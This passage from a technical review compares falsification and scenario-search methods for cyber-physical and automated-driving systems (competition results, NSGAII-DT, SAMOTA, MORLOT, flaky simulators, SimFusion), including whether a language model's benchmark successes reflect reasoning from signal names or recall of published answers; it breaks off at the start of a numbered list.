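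There were exceptions in this group. ARIsTEO needed 8.5 simulations on AT52 where random search needed 74.1, and its 2025 average of 5.5 suggests the advantage is real. ConBO-LS was almost four times faster than random search on NN.

Surrogates did better where random search sometimes ran out of budget. Including the simulations spent on failed searches, random search used about 830 simulations per violation on NNx, 1,400 on CCx and 1,600 on the pacemaker. ConBO-LS used 144, 244 and 201, respectively. ARIsTEO clearly improved on random search only for NNx.

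Random search never violated AT1 or CC4. ConBO-LS violated AT1 in half its searches and CC4 in one, while ARIsTEO violated neither. Tools without a surrogate had the best results on these two requirements. One of them, CRLFal, violated AT1 in every search and CC4 in eight of ten, with a fifteenth of the usual budget. Across all 16 gearbox and car requirements, it found violations in 158 of 160 searches.

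Some of CRLFal's successes came before it could have learned much. It found violations of CC2 after 4.2 simulations on average and of CC5 after 4.5. A barely trained policy network may well choose similar values at every step, so its first signals could be nearly constant. Independent random draws almost never produce such signals. The competition did not test constant signals separately, so its results don't show how much of CRLFal's advantage comes from them.

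### How far signal names explain the language model's results

GLLMPro needed fewer than five simulations on average on nine requirements, including AT1 and the pacemaker. GPT-5 could have inferred the failing inputs from the signal names, or the benchmarks could have been in its training data. The gearbox requirements date from 2015, and the competition keeps its models and validation results in a public archive.

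General knowledge of cars is enough for AT1. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues inspected the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, which inferred from the prompt that high throttle and low braking were needed. In their tests with gpt-5-nano, adding the names and the formula cut the average number of simulations from 11.4 to 1.0 on CC1 and from 14.7 to 1.0 on CC3. It made no clear difference on AT52 (7.3 and 8.7), since knowing what a throttle is is not enough to predict when the gearbox will shift. On CC5, the extra information reduced successes from ten to five.

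GLLMPro's results follow a similar pattern. It was slower than random search on AT51 and AT54, which concern gears, and it violated CC5 in only seven searches. If GPT-5 had simply recalled failing inputs, it should have done well on these requirements too, because they are as public as AT1.

GLLMPro's result on AT6abc is also hard to reconcile with recall. Any input that violates AT6a also violates AT6abc, so AT6abc cannot be harder to violate, yet GLLMPro needed 350.8 simulations for AT6abc and 30.7 for AT6a. The longer formula may have led the model to try to violate AT6b or AT6c, which are harder.

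Reasoning from names therefore looks like a better explanation than recall, but removing the names does not distinguish between the two, because a name such as "throttle" can help a model both reason about the physics and recognise the benchmark. A better test would keep the names and change the system so that the published answer no longer works, for instance by adding a speed limiter that activates at full throttle.

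Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that gpt-5-nano, given unlabelled inputs and no formula, violated NNx on its first attempt in all ten searches. In the same free format, ARIsTEO, ForeSee and ConBO-LS never did. Names and recall cannot explain this result. The failing signal may be so simple that a language model's first guess hits it. A set-up mistake is also possible, as ARIsTEO got a perfect score on NNx in 2021 because it used the wrong input range.

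Simple signals solve many of these problems. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* bases its search on the observation that coarse inputs often cause a failure at once or need only small changes to do so. Holding each of the gearbox's two pedals at an extreme gives only four constant signals, and one of them violates AT1. A baseline that tried all four before starting any search would be a fairer comparison for GLLMPro than random draws.

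### Changes of format and year

The input format strongly affects random search on other gear requirements, as it does on AT51. In the free format, random search needed only 4.1 simulations on AT52, but its successes on AT54 fell from ten to three. CRLFal and FlexiFal support only the fixed format. Their entries in the free-format table are copied from the fixed-format table, so they are not comparable with random search there. ForeSee's gearbox and car results are also the same in both tables.

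Some results changed greatly between years without explanation. ARIsTEO violated AT6c in all ten free-format searches in 2025 and in none in 2026, although the reported settings were the same. Chance cannot account for this difference. The random-search figures for the gearbox and the cars are identical in both years, so the baseline there still comes from one set of ten searches, and any luck in that set affects the comparisons in both years.

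More importantly, FReaK, the Koopman-model tool from Bak and colleagues, did not take part in 2026, so that year's tables alone make surrogates look weaker than they are. In the 2025 free-format results of Khandait and colleagues, FReaK violated AT54 after 2.4 simulations on average, while random search used about 4,400 per violation. FReaK also violated the steam condenser's requirement in all ten searches, which no tool did in 2026, and needed 45.1 simulations on average.

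FReaK's figures need checking too. Its 2025 average for CCx in the fixed format is 1,723.6 simulations over seven successful searches, which is above the limit of 1,500.

### How much the comparison can bear

Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner, writing that no tool has a definitive advantage and that many teams tested only some of the requirements. They write that engineers should choose a tool according to their needs. The way teams count simulations is also a reason to be cautious about ranking the tools.

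The published means should cover successful searches only, but at least one ConBO-LS entry does not. It lists a single success on CC4, with a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500, which would be equal if they covered only that search. If the other nine searches count as 1,500 each, the successful one took about 373 simulations. Other ConBO-LS means may also include failed searches, which would make the tool look slower than it was.

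Because ConBO-LS shares one budget among a model's requirements, its position in the table also depends partly on which requirements it tried to violate first. Its four AT6 results come from the same searches, so they are not independent pieces of evidence that it is slower than random search.

Tuning favours some of the other tools. The simulation counts leave out FlexiFal's trial runs and the work that went into ATheNA's formulas, while random search needs no such preparation.

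The competition doesn't compare computing time either, and its simulators are fast. At half a second per run, the 472 simulations that random search needed on AT6b take about four minutes, and CRLFal's 53 take less than half a minute, not counting time spent training its networks. On LuxSpace's satellite simulator, 472 simulations would take 28 days and 53 would take three days.

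## Decision trees that narrow an evolutionary search: pedestrian scenarios

Most tools in the competition score a run with one number, its robustness. Engineers who test pedestrian-protection systems often use several separate fitness functions instead, such as how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast it was going at that moment. These measures have different units, and a fast near miss may matter as much as a slow collision.

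NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, can search on several fitness functions at once. It relies on Pareto dominance. One scenario dominates another if it is no worse on any fitness function and better on at least one. Suppose the car passes 0.4 metres from the pedestrian at 35 km/h in scenario A, 0.9 metres away at 30 km/h in B, and 0.1 metres away at 20 km/h in C. A dominates B because the car is closer and faster in A. Neither A nor C dominates the other, so the search keeps both. The scenarios that no other scenario dominates form the Pareto front.

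In each generation, NSGA-II creates new scenarios by crossover and mutation, simulates them and pools them with the best ones so far. It keeps the better half of the pool, ranked by dominance. Among equally ranked scenarios, it picks those whose fitness values differ most from the others, which keeps the front spread out.

### Neural networks as a filter

In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues tried to avoid simulating scenarios that NSGA-II would discard. They tested PeVi, a camera system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in the commercial driving simulator PreScan. Each simulation took about two minutes. The inputs were the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. The search minimised three values: the distance between car and pedestrian, the pedestrian's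 distance from the warning area directly ahead of the car, and the time to collision.

A neural network predicts each of these values, with a margin of error meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The prediction minus the margin is the optimistic value, since lower is better for the search, and the prediction plus the margin is the pessimistic value. The next generation is then chosen as follows:

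1. Rank the pool, using true values for scenarios that have already run and optimistic values for the rest.
2. If the top scenario has already run, keep it and move on to the next.
3. If it has not, simulate the untried scenario with the best pessimistic rank, and rank the pool again.
4. Stop when the next generation is full, and discard the remaining untried scenarios without simulating them.

If no true value is better than its optimistic value, this procedure keeps the same scenarios as NSGA-II would from the same pool. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues put the chance of identical behaviour at 97.5% per generation, because only 2.5% of true values should be better than the optimistic value. But that 2.5% applies to a single prediction, and each generation had ten new scenarios with three predictions each. If the errors were independent, all 30 predictions would meet the condition 47% of the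 time. The two searches may still agree more often than that, because a wrong prediction does not always change which scenarios survive.

The filter reduced the average number of simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9. The researchers ran each search 40 times for 150 minutes and compared the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of fitness values the Pareto front covers. The filtered search had a higher average hypervolume than plain NSGA-II, but the difference was not statistically significant. The filtered search was significantly better than random search from 30 minutes onwards.

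This comparison leaves out the 1,000 simulations that the researchers used to choose and train the networks, which would take about 33 hours to run. A 150-minute search has time for about 75 simulations, and the filter saves roughly 20 in that time, so it would take about 50 searches to save 1,000 simulations.

The test was also easy for the networks, because PeVi only gives warnings and the car and the pedestrian moved at constant speeds. The three fitness values therefore depend almost entirely on the starting positions, speeds and directions, regardless of what PeVi detects. A short geometric calculation could probably have replaced the networks and most of the simulations, so the study is weak evidence that such networks could predict the behaviour of a car that brakes by itself.

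### Searching inside the leaves of a tree

Two years later, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, used a surrogate to decide where to search. Their method, NSGAII-DT, alternates between NSGA-II and a decision tree:

1. Simulate an initial population of scenarios spread over the input space.
2. Run NSGA-II for five generations.
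3. Label every scenario simulated so far as critical (a failure) or non-critical.
4. Fit a classification tree to these labels, and pick the leaves in which more than half of the scenarios are critical.
5. Run NSGA-II for five generations inside each of these leaves, starting from the scenarios already there and keeping new ones within the leaf's input ranges.
6. Return to step 3 until the time runs out.

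The tree needs no extra simulations because it reuses results from the search. As in Bayesian optimisation, there are no spurious failures. DTFal draws random inputs from its chosen leaf, whereas NSGAII-DT continues to breed scenarios there.

As a small example, suppose a car drives through a car park at 0.1 to 3 metres per second, and a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car waits up to 5 seconds before stepping out. The tester has simulated 12 scenarios. In five of them, the car drove at 1.5 metres per second or less and always stopped in time. The other seven were:

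| Car speed (m/s) | Pedestrian's waiting time (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | critical |
| 2.1 | 3.6 | safe |
| 2.2 | 1.6 | critical |
| 2.4 | 4.5 | safe |
| 2.6 | 0.4 | safe |
| 2.7 | 1.2 | critical |
| 2.9 | 2.4 | critical |

The tree first splits the scenarios at a speed of 1.75, which separates the five slow ones from the rest. It then splits the fast ones at a waiting time of 3 seconds. The leaf with higher speeds and shorter waits contains five scenarios, four of them critical, and covers 26% of the input space. NSGA-II now searches only this region, where it might combine a speed of 2.9 with a wait of 1.6 seconds. Once it has tried more short waits, the next tree may also exclude those below 0.8 seconds, where the car detects the pedestrian early enough to stop.

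### Emergency braking and valet parking

The original experiment tested an automatic emergency braking system from the company IEE. A scenario was critical if the system detected a pedestrian with more than 50% certainty and the car still hit the pedestrian at over 30 km/h. Four of the nine inputs described the weather, fog, visibility and road shape, and the other five were the same as for PeVi.

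Nejati and colleagues later repeated the comparison on an automated valet parking system. They varied only the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed and waiting time. Plain NSGA-II was the baseline in both studies.

| | Emergency braking (2018) | Valet parking (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | PreScan | PreScan |
| Average time per simulation | 1.2 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Time per search | 24 hours | at least 300 minutes |
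| Searches per method | 15 | 10 |
| Distinct critical scenarios, NSGA-II | 411 | 639 |
| Distinct critical scenarios, NSGAII-DT | 731 | 1,733 |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The 2018 counts are totals over all 15 searches. The 2023 counts must be totals too, because a single search had time for only about 950 simulations. On average, a valet-parking search therefore found 173 distinct critical scenarios with the decision tree and 64 without it.

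NSGAII-DT also found more failures than NSGA-II in the replication, but the results for the quality of the Pareto fronts were less consistent. In 2018, NSGAII-DT had a significantly higher hypervolume after 24 hours and a significantly better spread, a measure of how evenly the scenarios cover the front. In the replication, its hypervolume was higher at first, but NSGA-II caught up by the end, and the spreads were almost the same. Generational distance measures how far the scenarios lie from the best front any search found. The difference was not significant in 2018, and in the replication NSGA-II was slightly better after 300 minutes.

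Nejati and colleagues suspect that spread and generational distance are misleading here, because both work best for populations of equal size and the populations in NSGAII-DT vary with the number of scenarios in each leaf. The spread advantage in 2018 may therefore have been an artefact. Hypervolume does not depend on population size in this way, so its result is easier to interpret. With only three inputs, plain NSGA-II probably had enough time to find the same front, and the tree only sped up the search.

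During the emergency-braking searches, the trees' regions shrank from an average of 17.2% of the input space to 3.5%. By the end, the trees correctly classified up to 89% of the critical scenarios, compared with 50% at the start. But the researchers measured this on the same scenarios they had used to fit the trees, so it does not show how well the trees would classify new ones.

Neither study included random search as a baseline. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (Sorokin and Kerscher, 2024) added it in tests of a valet parking system with the same three inputs. After about 1,000 simulations, random search had found an average of 28 distinct failures over ten runs, NSGAII-DT had found 69, and the paper's own method had found 93. That method replaces the decision tree with a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundaries can be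 curved. The regions a tree produces are always boxes, which may include areas where scenarios pass or where the search has not tried any.

### When two failures are really one

These counts depend on how each study defined distinct failures. The 2018 study counted two scenarios as distinct if they differed in the weather or road settings, or if a continuous input differed by "a significant margin". Ben Abdessalem and colleagues do not say how large that margin was. The replication counted scenarios as distinct if any input differed at all.

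Under the looser rule, failing scenarios with car speeds of 2.90 and 2.91 metres per second count as two distinct failures. Since the inputs are continuous, nearly every new scenario is distinct, so the count is close to the total number of failing simulations. A search that stays in a failing region will score highly even if it keeps finding the same failure. In the example above, suppose 80% of the scenarios in the chosen leaf fail and none fail elsewhere. Random draws from the leaf would then fail nearly four times as often as random draws from the whole space, without revealing any new kind of failure.

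In the 2018 totals, NSGA-II produced 708 distinct scenarios over 15 searches, or about 47 per search, although each search had time for more than 1,000 simulations. Either the margin merged a great many scenarios, or the count covers only those that each search returned at the end. NSGAII-DT produced 1,045 distinct scenarios, of which 70% were critical, compared with 58% for NSGA-II. Most of its advantage therefore came from producing more distinct scenarios rather than a higher share of critical ones. If the count covers only returned scenarios, part of the advantage may come from how the methods collect results, because NSGAII-DT gathers the best scenarios from several leaves.

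Nejati, who had also worked on the original study, and colleagues think the measure may be adequate for these two systems but not in general. Under this measure, moving a second pedestrian who is nowhere near the collision would create a "distinct" failure, and so would moving the first pedestrian slightly to one side.

They point to a stricter definition by Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021), in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*. This definition requires a minimum percentage of the inputs to differ, and a continuous input counts as different only if its two values are further apart than a set percentage of its range. For example, if speed can vary from 0 to 10 metres per second and the threshold is 15%, then 3 and 4 metres per second count as the same.

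This makes a large difference when there are few inputs. Even if two valet-parking scenarios counted as distinct when only one of their three inputs differed by 15% of its range, the whole input space could hold at most 343 mutually distinct scenarios. Each search found 173 failures on average, about half that maximum. If failures occupy only a small part of the space, many of the 173 must be near-duplicates.

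Zhong and colleagues also tested an adapted version of NSGAII-DT on driving software in the CARLA simulator. They compared it with their own method, AutoFuzz, which uses a neural network to choose promising scenarios and rejects near-duplicates before simulating them. In a left-turn scenario, every violation AutoFuzz found was unique under the stricter definition. For the three methods that did not remove duplicates, including NSGAII-DT, the shares of unique violations were 42%, 22% and 10%. Zhong and colleagues do not report which figure belongs to which method, but at least 58% of the violations NSGAII-DT found were duplicates.

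The gap between the methods also depended on the thresholds. At the loosest of nine settings, AutoFuzz found 175 unique violations and NSGAII-DT found 138. At a middle setting the counts were 169 and 92, and at one of the strictest they were 26 and 1. AutoFuzz had an advantage in this test because it applied the same definition of a unique violation during its search. The tree also had trouble with the larger number of inputs in the CARLA scenarios, which had 26 or more. It tended to stop splitting very early, so the researchers reduced the improvement required for a split to a hundredth of its original value.

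Nejati and colleagues object that testers have to choose these thresholds for each system, which makes results hard to compare or replicate. Sorokin and Kerscher avoid setting thresholds on the inputs. They divide the failing range of each fitness function into 50 intervals and count failures in the same cell of the resulting grid as one. The tree's advantage over random search therefore does not come from counting almost identical outcomes more than once. But each interval is only 2% of the range, so failures with the same cause can still fall into many cells.

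### Covering the failing region

Counting failures, however strictly, does not show whether a search has missed part of the failing region. To measure this, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, simulated a regular grid of scenarios and recorded which ones failed. They then averaged the distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure found by a search, so a lower average means better coverage.

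They tested NSGA-II on valet parking and on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with three definitions of failure for each. NSGA-II never covered the failing region better than random search. For valet parking, random search covered it better under one definition and equally well under the two stricter ones. Changes that made NSGA-II explore more reduced the gap by about half on average, but it still did not beat random search.

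The researchers think a basic feature of Pareto search helps explain this. Suppose a failure is any collision above a certain speed. The failing scenarios then fill an area in the plane of distance and speed, but the Pareto front is only a curve along the edge of that area. As NSGA-II improves its scenarios, it moves them towards this curve and away from milder failures. Random search does not steer scenarios this way, so its failures are spread over the whole area.

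The study did not include NSGAII-DT, so the coverage of NSGAII-DT is unknown. Searching several leaves separately should help spread the failures out, but the search within each leaf still favours the most severe ones. A tree may also leave out a small failing region if that region falls in a leaf of mostly safe scenarios, and NSGAII-DT does not search such leaves again unless a later tree relabels them.

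Measuring coverage requires a full grid of simulations, which is feasible with three inputs but not with nine.

### Failures that are not the system's fault

Some of the critical scenarios in the emergency-braking study were distinct but not useful to engineers, because the pedestrian walked into the side of the car, which braking cannot reliably prevent. The fitness functions did not distinguish these collisions from those where the front of the car hit the pedestrian. For the replication, Nejati and colleagues measured the distance from the front of the car and penalised approaches from the side, so that side collisions no longer counted as critical.

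Input ranges can cause the same problem. Nejati and colleagues note that both systems fail if the car drives at 100 km/h, far above the urban speed limits they were designed for. That speed is outside the systems' operating conditions, so a failure there does not reveal a fault.

Zhong and colleagues used a stricter filter in CARLA. They counted a collision only if the other party was in view of the front camera and the car had not stopped. They also checked a sample by hand and found that the car could have avoided those collisions by manoeuvring correctly.

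Invalid failures do more harm in NSGAII-DT than in random search, because they influence which scenarios NSGAII-DT simulates next. If side collisions count as critical, the tree may select a region full of them, and the search will then run its simulations there. The 2018 count of 731 for NSGAII-DT and the count of 411 for NSGA-II each include an unknown number of invalid failures.

Real failures can also be labeled non-critical by mistake. In early emergency-braking results, the trees did not mark curved roads as critical, although pedestrians come into the camera's view later there. The researchers found an error in the sensor's time-to-collision output, which had caused them to mislabel some real collisions. After the correction, curved roads appeared in the critical regions. Three IEE engineers confirmed that this matched their experience and said that a wider camera view or a second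 camera might help the system detect pedestrians sooner on bends.

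## Global and local surrogates for many safety requirements: SAMOTA

The pedestrian studies looked only for collisions, but a complete driving system has to meet many unrelated requirements, such as stopping at red lights and staying in lane. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) developed SAMOTA (Surrogate-Assisted Many-Objective Testing Approach) for this situation in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*. They tried it on Pylot, open-source driving software that uses several neural networks for tasks such as detecting traffic lights and tracking obstacles, with CARLA as the simulator. Each simulation took five to ten minutes, so a two-hour search could run a few dozen at most.

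### One failure for each requirement

The car had to follow the centre of its lane, obey traffic rules, reach its destination in time, and avoid collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and static objects such as traffic signs. Each of these six requirements had its own fitness function.

NSGA-II relies on Pareto dominance, which rarely ranks one scenario above another when there are six fitness functions. If the fitness values of two scenarios are independent, one of them dominates the other half the time with two functions, but only about 3% of the time with six. Nearly every scenario then belongs to the Pareto front.

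MOSA, a genetic algorithm for generating software tests, avoids this problem by treating each requirement as a separate goal. It stores the best violating scenario for each requirement in an archive. Once the search finds a violation of one requirement, it concentrates on the others. FITEST works the same way but shrinks its population as fewer requirements remain. SAMOTA keeps the archive and replaces most simulations with predictions.

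### The search loop

A scenario in SAMOTA is a list of settings chosen before the run. They include the type of road, the start and end points, the positions and types of other vehicles, the number of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. The search works as follows:

1. Simulate six varied scenarios, one for each requirement, and store the results in a database.
2. For each requirement not yet violated, fit a global surrogate to every scenario in the database.
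3. Run a genetic algorithm on these surrogates. For each requirement, pick the scenario with the worst predicted outcome for the car and the scenario with the most uncertain prediction.
4. Simulate the chosen scenarios, add them to the database and update the archive.
5. For each remaining requirement, take the 20% of simulated scenarios that came closest to a violation and group similar ones into clusters of at least five. Fit a local surrogate to each cluster, and use a genetic algorithm to find the scenario with the worst predicted outcome.
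6. Simulate these scenarios too, update the database and the archive, and return to step 2 until the time runs out.

SAMOTA uses global surrogates to look for promising regions and local surrogates to model each region more closely. It uses clustering to keep unrelated regions separate. If the car nearly hits something at a rainy junction and also on a sunny bend, a single model of both regions may describe neither well.

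### Combining three models

Each global surrogate is an ensemble of three models: Kriging (another name for a Gaussian process), a polynomial, and a radial basis function network, which is a small neural network that adds up bell-shaped curves. For an ensemble of k models with training errors e₁ to eₖ, let E be the sum of the errors. The combined prediction is

y(x) = w₁y₁(x) + … + wₖyₖ(x), with wᵢ = (E − eᵢ) / ((k − 1)E).

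The weights add up to 1, and a model with a larger error gets a smaller weight. The uncertainty is the largest difference between any two predictions,

u(x) = max |yᵢ(x) − yⱼ(x)|.

Suppose the models predict the smallest distance in metres between the car and another vehicle, and their training errors are 0.5 for Kriging, 1.5 for the polynomial and 3.0 for the network. E is 5, so the weights are 4.5/10, 3.5/10 and 2/10, or 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. For three untried scenarios, the predictions might be:

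| Scenario | Kriging | Polynomial | Network | Combined | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 5.35 | 7.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.05 | 0.3 |

SAMOTA simulates A because it has the lowest predicted distance, and B because the models disagree most about it. It does not simulate C.

The three models agree closely on C, but they could all be wrong, because they are trained on the same simulations and all assume that similar scenarios have similar outcomes. If none of the simulated scenarios had a cyclist at night, all three could predict a safe distance of three metres for a run in which Pylot fails to detect the cyclist.

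Large disagreement can be misleading too. Away from the data, a polynomial can rise or fall without limit, while the other two models usually level off. The scenario with the greatest disagreement is therefore often at the edge of the input space, even if the car's behaviour there is easy to predict. SAMOTA also picks this scenario without considering its predicted outcome, whereas acquisition functions in Bayesian optimisation usually combine the predicted outcome with its uncertainty.

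Another weakness is that the weights depend on training error. A Kriging model that assumes noise-free data passes exactly through every training point, so its training error is zero. It therefore gets a weight of 0.5, the maximum with three models, however badly it predicts new scenarios. Errors on held-out simulations would be a better basis for the weights.

### Results on Pylot

Ul Haq and colleagues first chose a type of local surrogate. They simulated 587 scenarios that covered every combination of values for any four settings, then compared Kriging, polynomials and radial basis networks, each with and without clustering, in 20 repetitions. Clustering significantly improved the results for all three types. With clustering, the types did not differ significantly, so the researchers chose the radial basis network because it needs little computation.

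In the main experiment, each method ran 20 times, for two hours each time. The baselines were MOSA, FITEST and a random search that also kept an archive. SAMOTA ran in two versions, one starting with an empty database and the other with a database of previously simulated scenarios. Each method was scored by the share of the six requirements for which it found a violation.

Each effect size below is the probability that a randomly chosen SAMOTA run violated more requirements than a randomly chosen run of the other method, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

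| Starting database | Against random search | Against MOSA | Against FITEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Filled | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

All six differences were statistically significant. MOSA and FITEST were not significantly better than random search, with effect sizes of 0.56 and 0.52. They completed about five generations in two hours, while SAMOTA completed more than 800 on its surrogates.

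With an empty database, SAMOTA was behind MOSA for the first 40 minutes and ahead after 80. Starting with a filled database helped during the first hour, but the benefit had disappeared after 80 minutes. Random search violated the fewest requirements on average throughout. No method's average rose above about 40% of the six requirements, so even SAMOTA typically violated only about two. Some of the others may have been impossible to violate with the available settings.

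Running simulations just to fill a database would not be worthwhile, because 587 simulations take 49 to 98 hours at five to ten minutes each, and the two versions of SAMOTA did not differ significantly after two hours of searching. Using a database makes sense if the simulations already exist from earlier tests.

### How much the models could learn in two hours

At the stated simulation times, two hours allow 12 to 24 simulations. The real number may have been closer to 30, because five generations of MOSA with six scenarios each require that many. SAMOTA uses six simulations to start. While all six requirements remain, a full round then takes up to 12 simulations for the global search and at least six for the local search. Starting from an empty database, SAMOTA therefore probably completed only about two rounds.

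Thirty simulations give the surrogates very little data, since a second-degree polynomial with ten inputs has 66 coefficients. Clustering could hardly have had any effect either, because two clusters need at least ten scenarios in total and the best 20% of 30 is only six. The test that favoured clustering had 587 scenarios.

Yet SAMOTA, starting from an empty database, clearly beat random search. A rough model may be enough if, for example, more traffic and worse weather both make failures more likely. Or the gain may have come from simulating scenarios at the edges of the input space, where the models disagree. Running the global and local searches separately would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study ran neither on its own. The chapter on SAMOTA in Ul Haq's doctoral thesis, *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* (2022), covers the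 same three questions: the choice of local surrogate, the number of requirements violated and the speed of the search.

SAMOTA also removes a requirement from the search only after finding a violation of it. If three of the four remaining requirements cannot be violated, about three-quarters of the later simulations go to those three.

### A comparison on other driving software

In *Dance of the ADS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used SAMOTA as a baseline for their method, ScenarioFuzz, in six-hour tests of the driving software Autoware. Across a straight road, a crossroads and a T-junction, SAMOTA found 26 scenarios with an error, ScenarioFuzz found 98, and AV-Fuzzer, which manipulates the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles, found 64.

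These counts are weak evidence of the quality of SAMOTA's surrogates, because the methods searched different sets of scenarios. SAMOTA could choose from three driving tasks, three types of location for other vehicles and eight kinds of weather. ScenarioFuzz could also add pedestrians and puddles and choose from many more positions and routes. In SAMOTA's scenarios, CARLA's autopilot drove the other vehicles, some of which went round in circles.

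The measure was also unfavourable to SAMOTA, which stops testing a requirement once it has found one violation. Of the 26 errors it found, 14 were red-light violations, which were common because Autoware did not recognise traffic lights in CARLA.

ScenarioFuzz also uses a surrogate, a neural network trained on up to 3,000 earlier tests, which selects at most three of every 100 candidate scenarios for simulation. The comparison therefore does not show that searching without a learned model works better, and it did not include random search.

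### Changing the scenario during the run: MORLOT

Because SAMOTA fixes its settings before the run, it cannot make the vehicle ahead brake just as fog sets in. Adding a setting for every moment would make the input space enormous. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) introduces MORLOT, which instead uses reinforcement learning to change the environment while the simulation runs.

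At each time step, MORLOT makes one small change or does nothing. It can adjust the throttle or steering of the vehicle ahead, the speed or direction of a pedestrian, the light, the weather or the fog. For each requirement it keeps a Q-table, which lists the expected total reward Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each action, it updates the entry by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

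where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and the maximum is over the next possible actions a′. MORLOT sets the learning rate α to 0.01 and the discount on future rewards γ to 0.9. For most requirements the reward is one divided by the distance to a violation, and it jumps to a million when a violation occurs. MORLOT usually takes its next action from the table of the unviolated requirement with the highest latest reward.

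The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that drives the car from camera and laser data. Each method ran ten times for four hours on each of three routes. MORLOT found violations of significantly more requirements than random search, MOSA and FITEST did, with effect sizes of 0.91 to 0.99 against random search.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment 20 times per route and traced this advantage to a setting in the published code. With the default setting, random search counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects reached zero. In many real collisions, the simulator's sensors registered contact while the calculated distance was still slightly above zero. MORLOT's code corrected the distance in these cases, so the collisions were counted for MORLOT.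 The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random search, sensors count | Random search, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the same collision measure, MORLOT and random search did not differ significantly on any route, either in violations or in requirements covered.

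MORLOT learned little because it rarely encountered the same situation twice, so its tables kept growing and it could seldom reuse an entry. Giamattei and colleagues found that the code stored situations as unrounded numbers. Rounding them as the original paper describes would still leave about 100,000 combinations of weather, fog and light alone. MORLOT also tended to keep searching for collisions with static objects, because coming close to one gave a high reward. No method caused such a collision in the replication.

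They then replaced the table with a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike, and gave it the single goal of causing a collision with the vehicle ahead. On the straight and right-turn routes, it caused about twice as many collisions as random search. On the left turn, it caused significantly fewer than random search because it learned to bring the two vehicles close together without a collision.

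SAMOTA ran on different driving software, so the flaw in MORLOT's baseline does not necessarily affect SAMOTA's results. But the evidence that SAMOTA beats random search comes from a single experiment by its developers.

### When the same scenario gives different results

SAMOTA simulates each scenario once and treats the result as correct. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) reran identical scenarios in five set-ups, including the combination of Pylot and CARLA used for SAMOTA. In one Pylot scenario, the car hit a bicycle in one run and missed it in another. Depending on the set-up, between 1% and 74% of scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

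In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each. The number of violations changed between runs in 31.3% of the scenarios. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave consistent results every time. Fixing the random seed does not eliminate this variation in CARLA, because pedestrians still move differently between runs (*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, 2025).

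Suppose the car crashes in 30% of runs of a certain scenario. A single simulation will miss the crash 70% of the time, and SAMOTA will then train its surrogates on a safe result. The surrogates' predictions may be similar and match the data, yet still underestimate the danger. Running every scenario three times would raise the chance of seeing the crash to 66%, but a search with time for 30 simulations could then try only ten scenarios.

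Repeating only the near misses would take fewer simulations. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise unreliable scenarios from a single run. In three set-ups, the classifiers had F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 82% to 96%. A search could use such a classifier to decide which scenarios to repeat.

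## A 2026 comparison on driving software: surrogate, full simulation or a simpler simulator

Testers can also use a learned model to choose which simulator should run a scenario. Detailed driving simulators such as CARLA and BeamNG.tech compute the car's physics and generate its sensor data. Simpler ones give the driving software the true positions of other road users and move the car with a few equations. A simple simulator needs no training, so it is an alternative to a surrogate. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in more than 27,000 runs, which took about 480 hours.

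They tested four search methods. All four use the genetic algorithm NSGA-II and differ only in how a new scenario gets its fitness values:

- **Detailed only:** every scenario runs in the detailed simulator.
- **Simple only:** every scenario runs in the simple simulator.
- **Surrogate:** a regression model predicts the fitness values. The search accepts a prediction if its whole error interval lies on one side of the line between pass and fail. Otherwise it runs the detailed simulator.
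- **SimFusion:** a classifier estimates the probability that the two simulators would give the same verdict. Above 0.8, the scenario runs in the simple simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one.

A failure counts only if it occurs in the detailed simulator, so the researchers re-ran failures from the simple simulator there.

### The error-interval rule

The surrogate search follows a method by Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*:

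1. Simulate an initial set of inputs.
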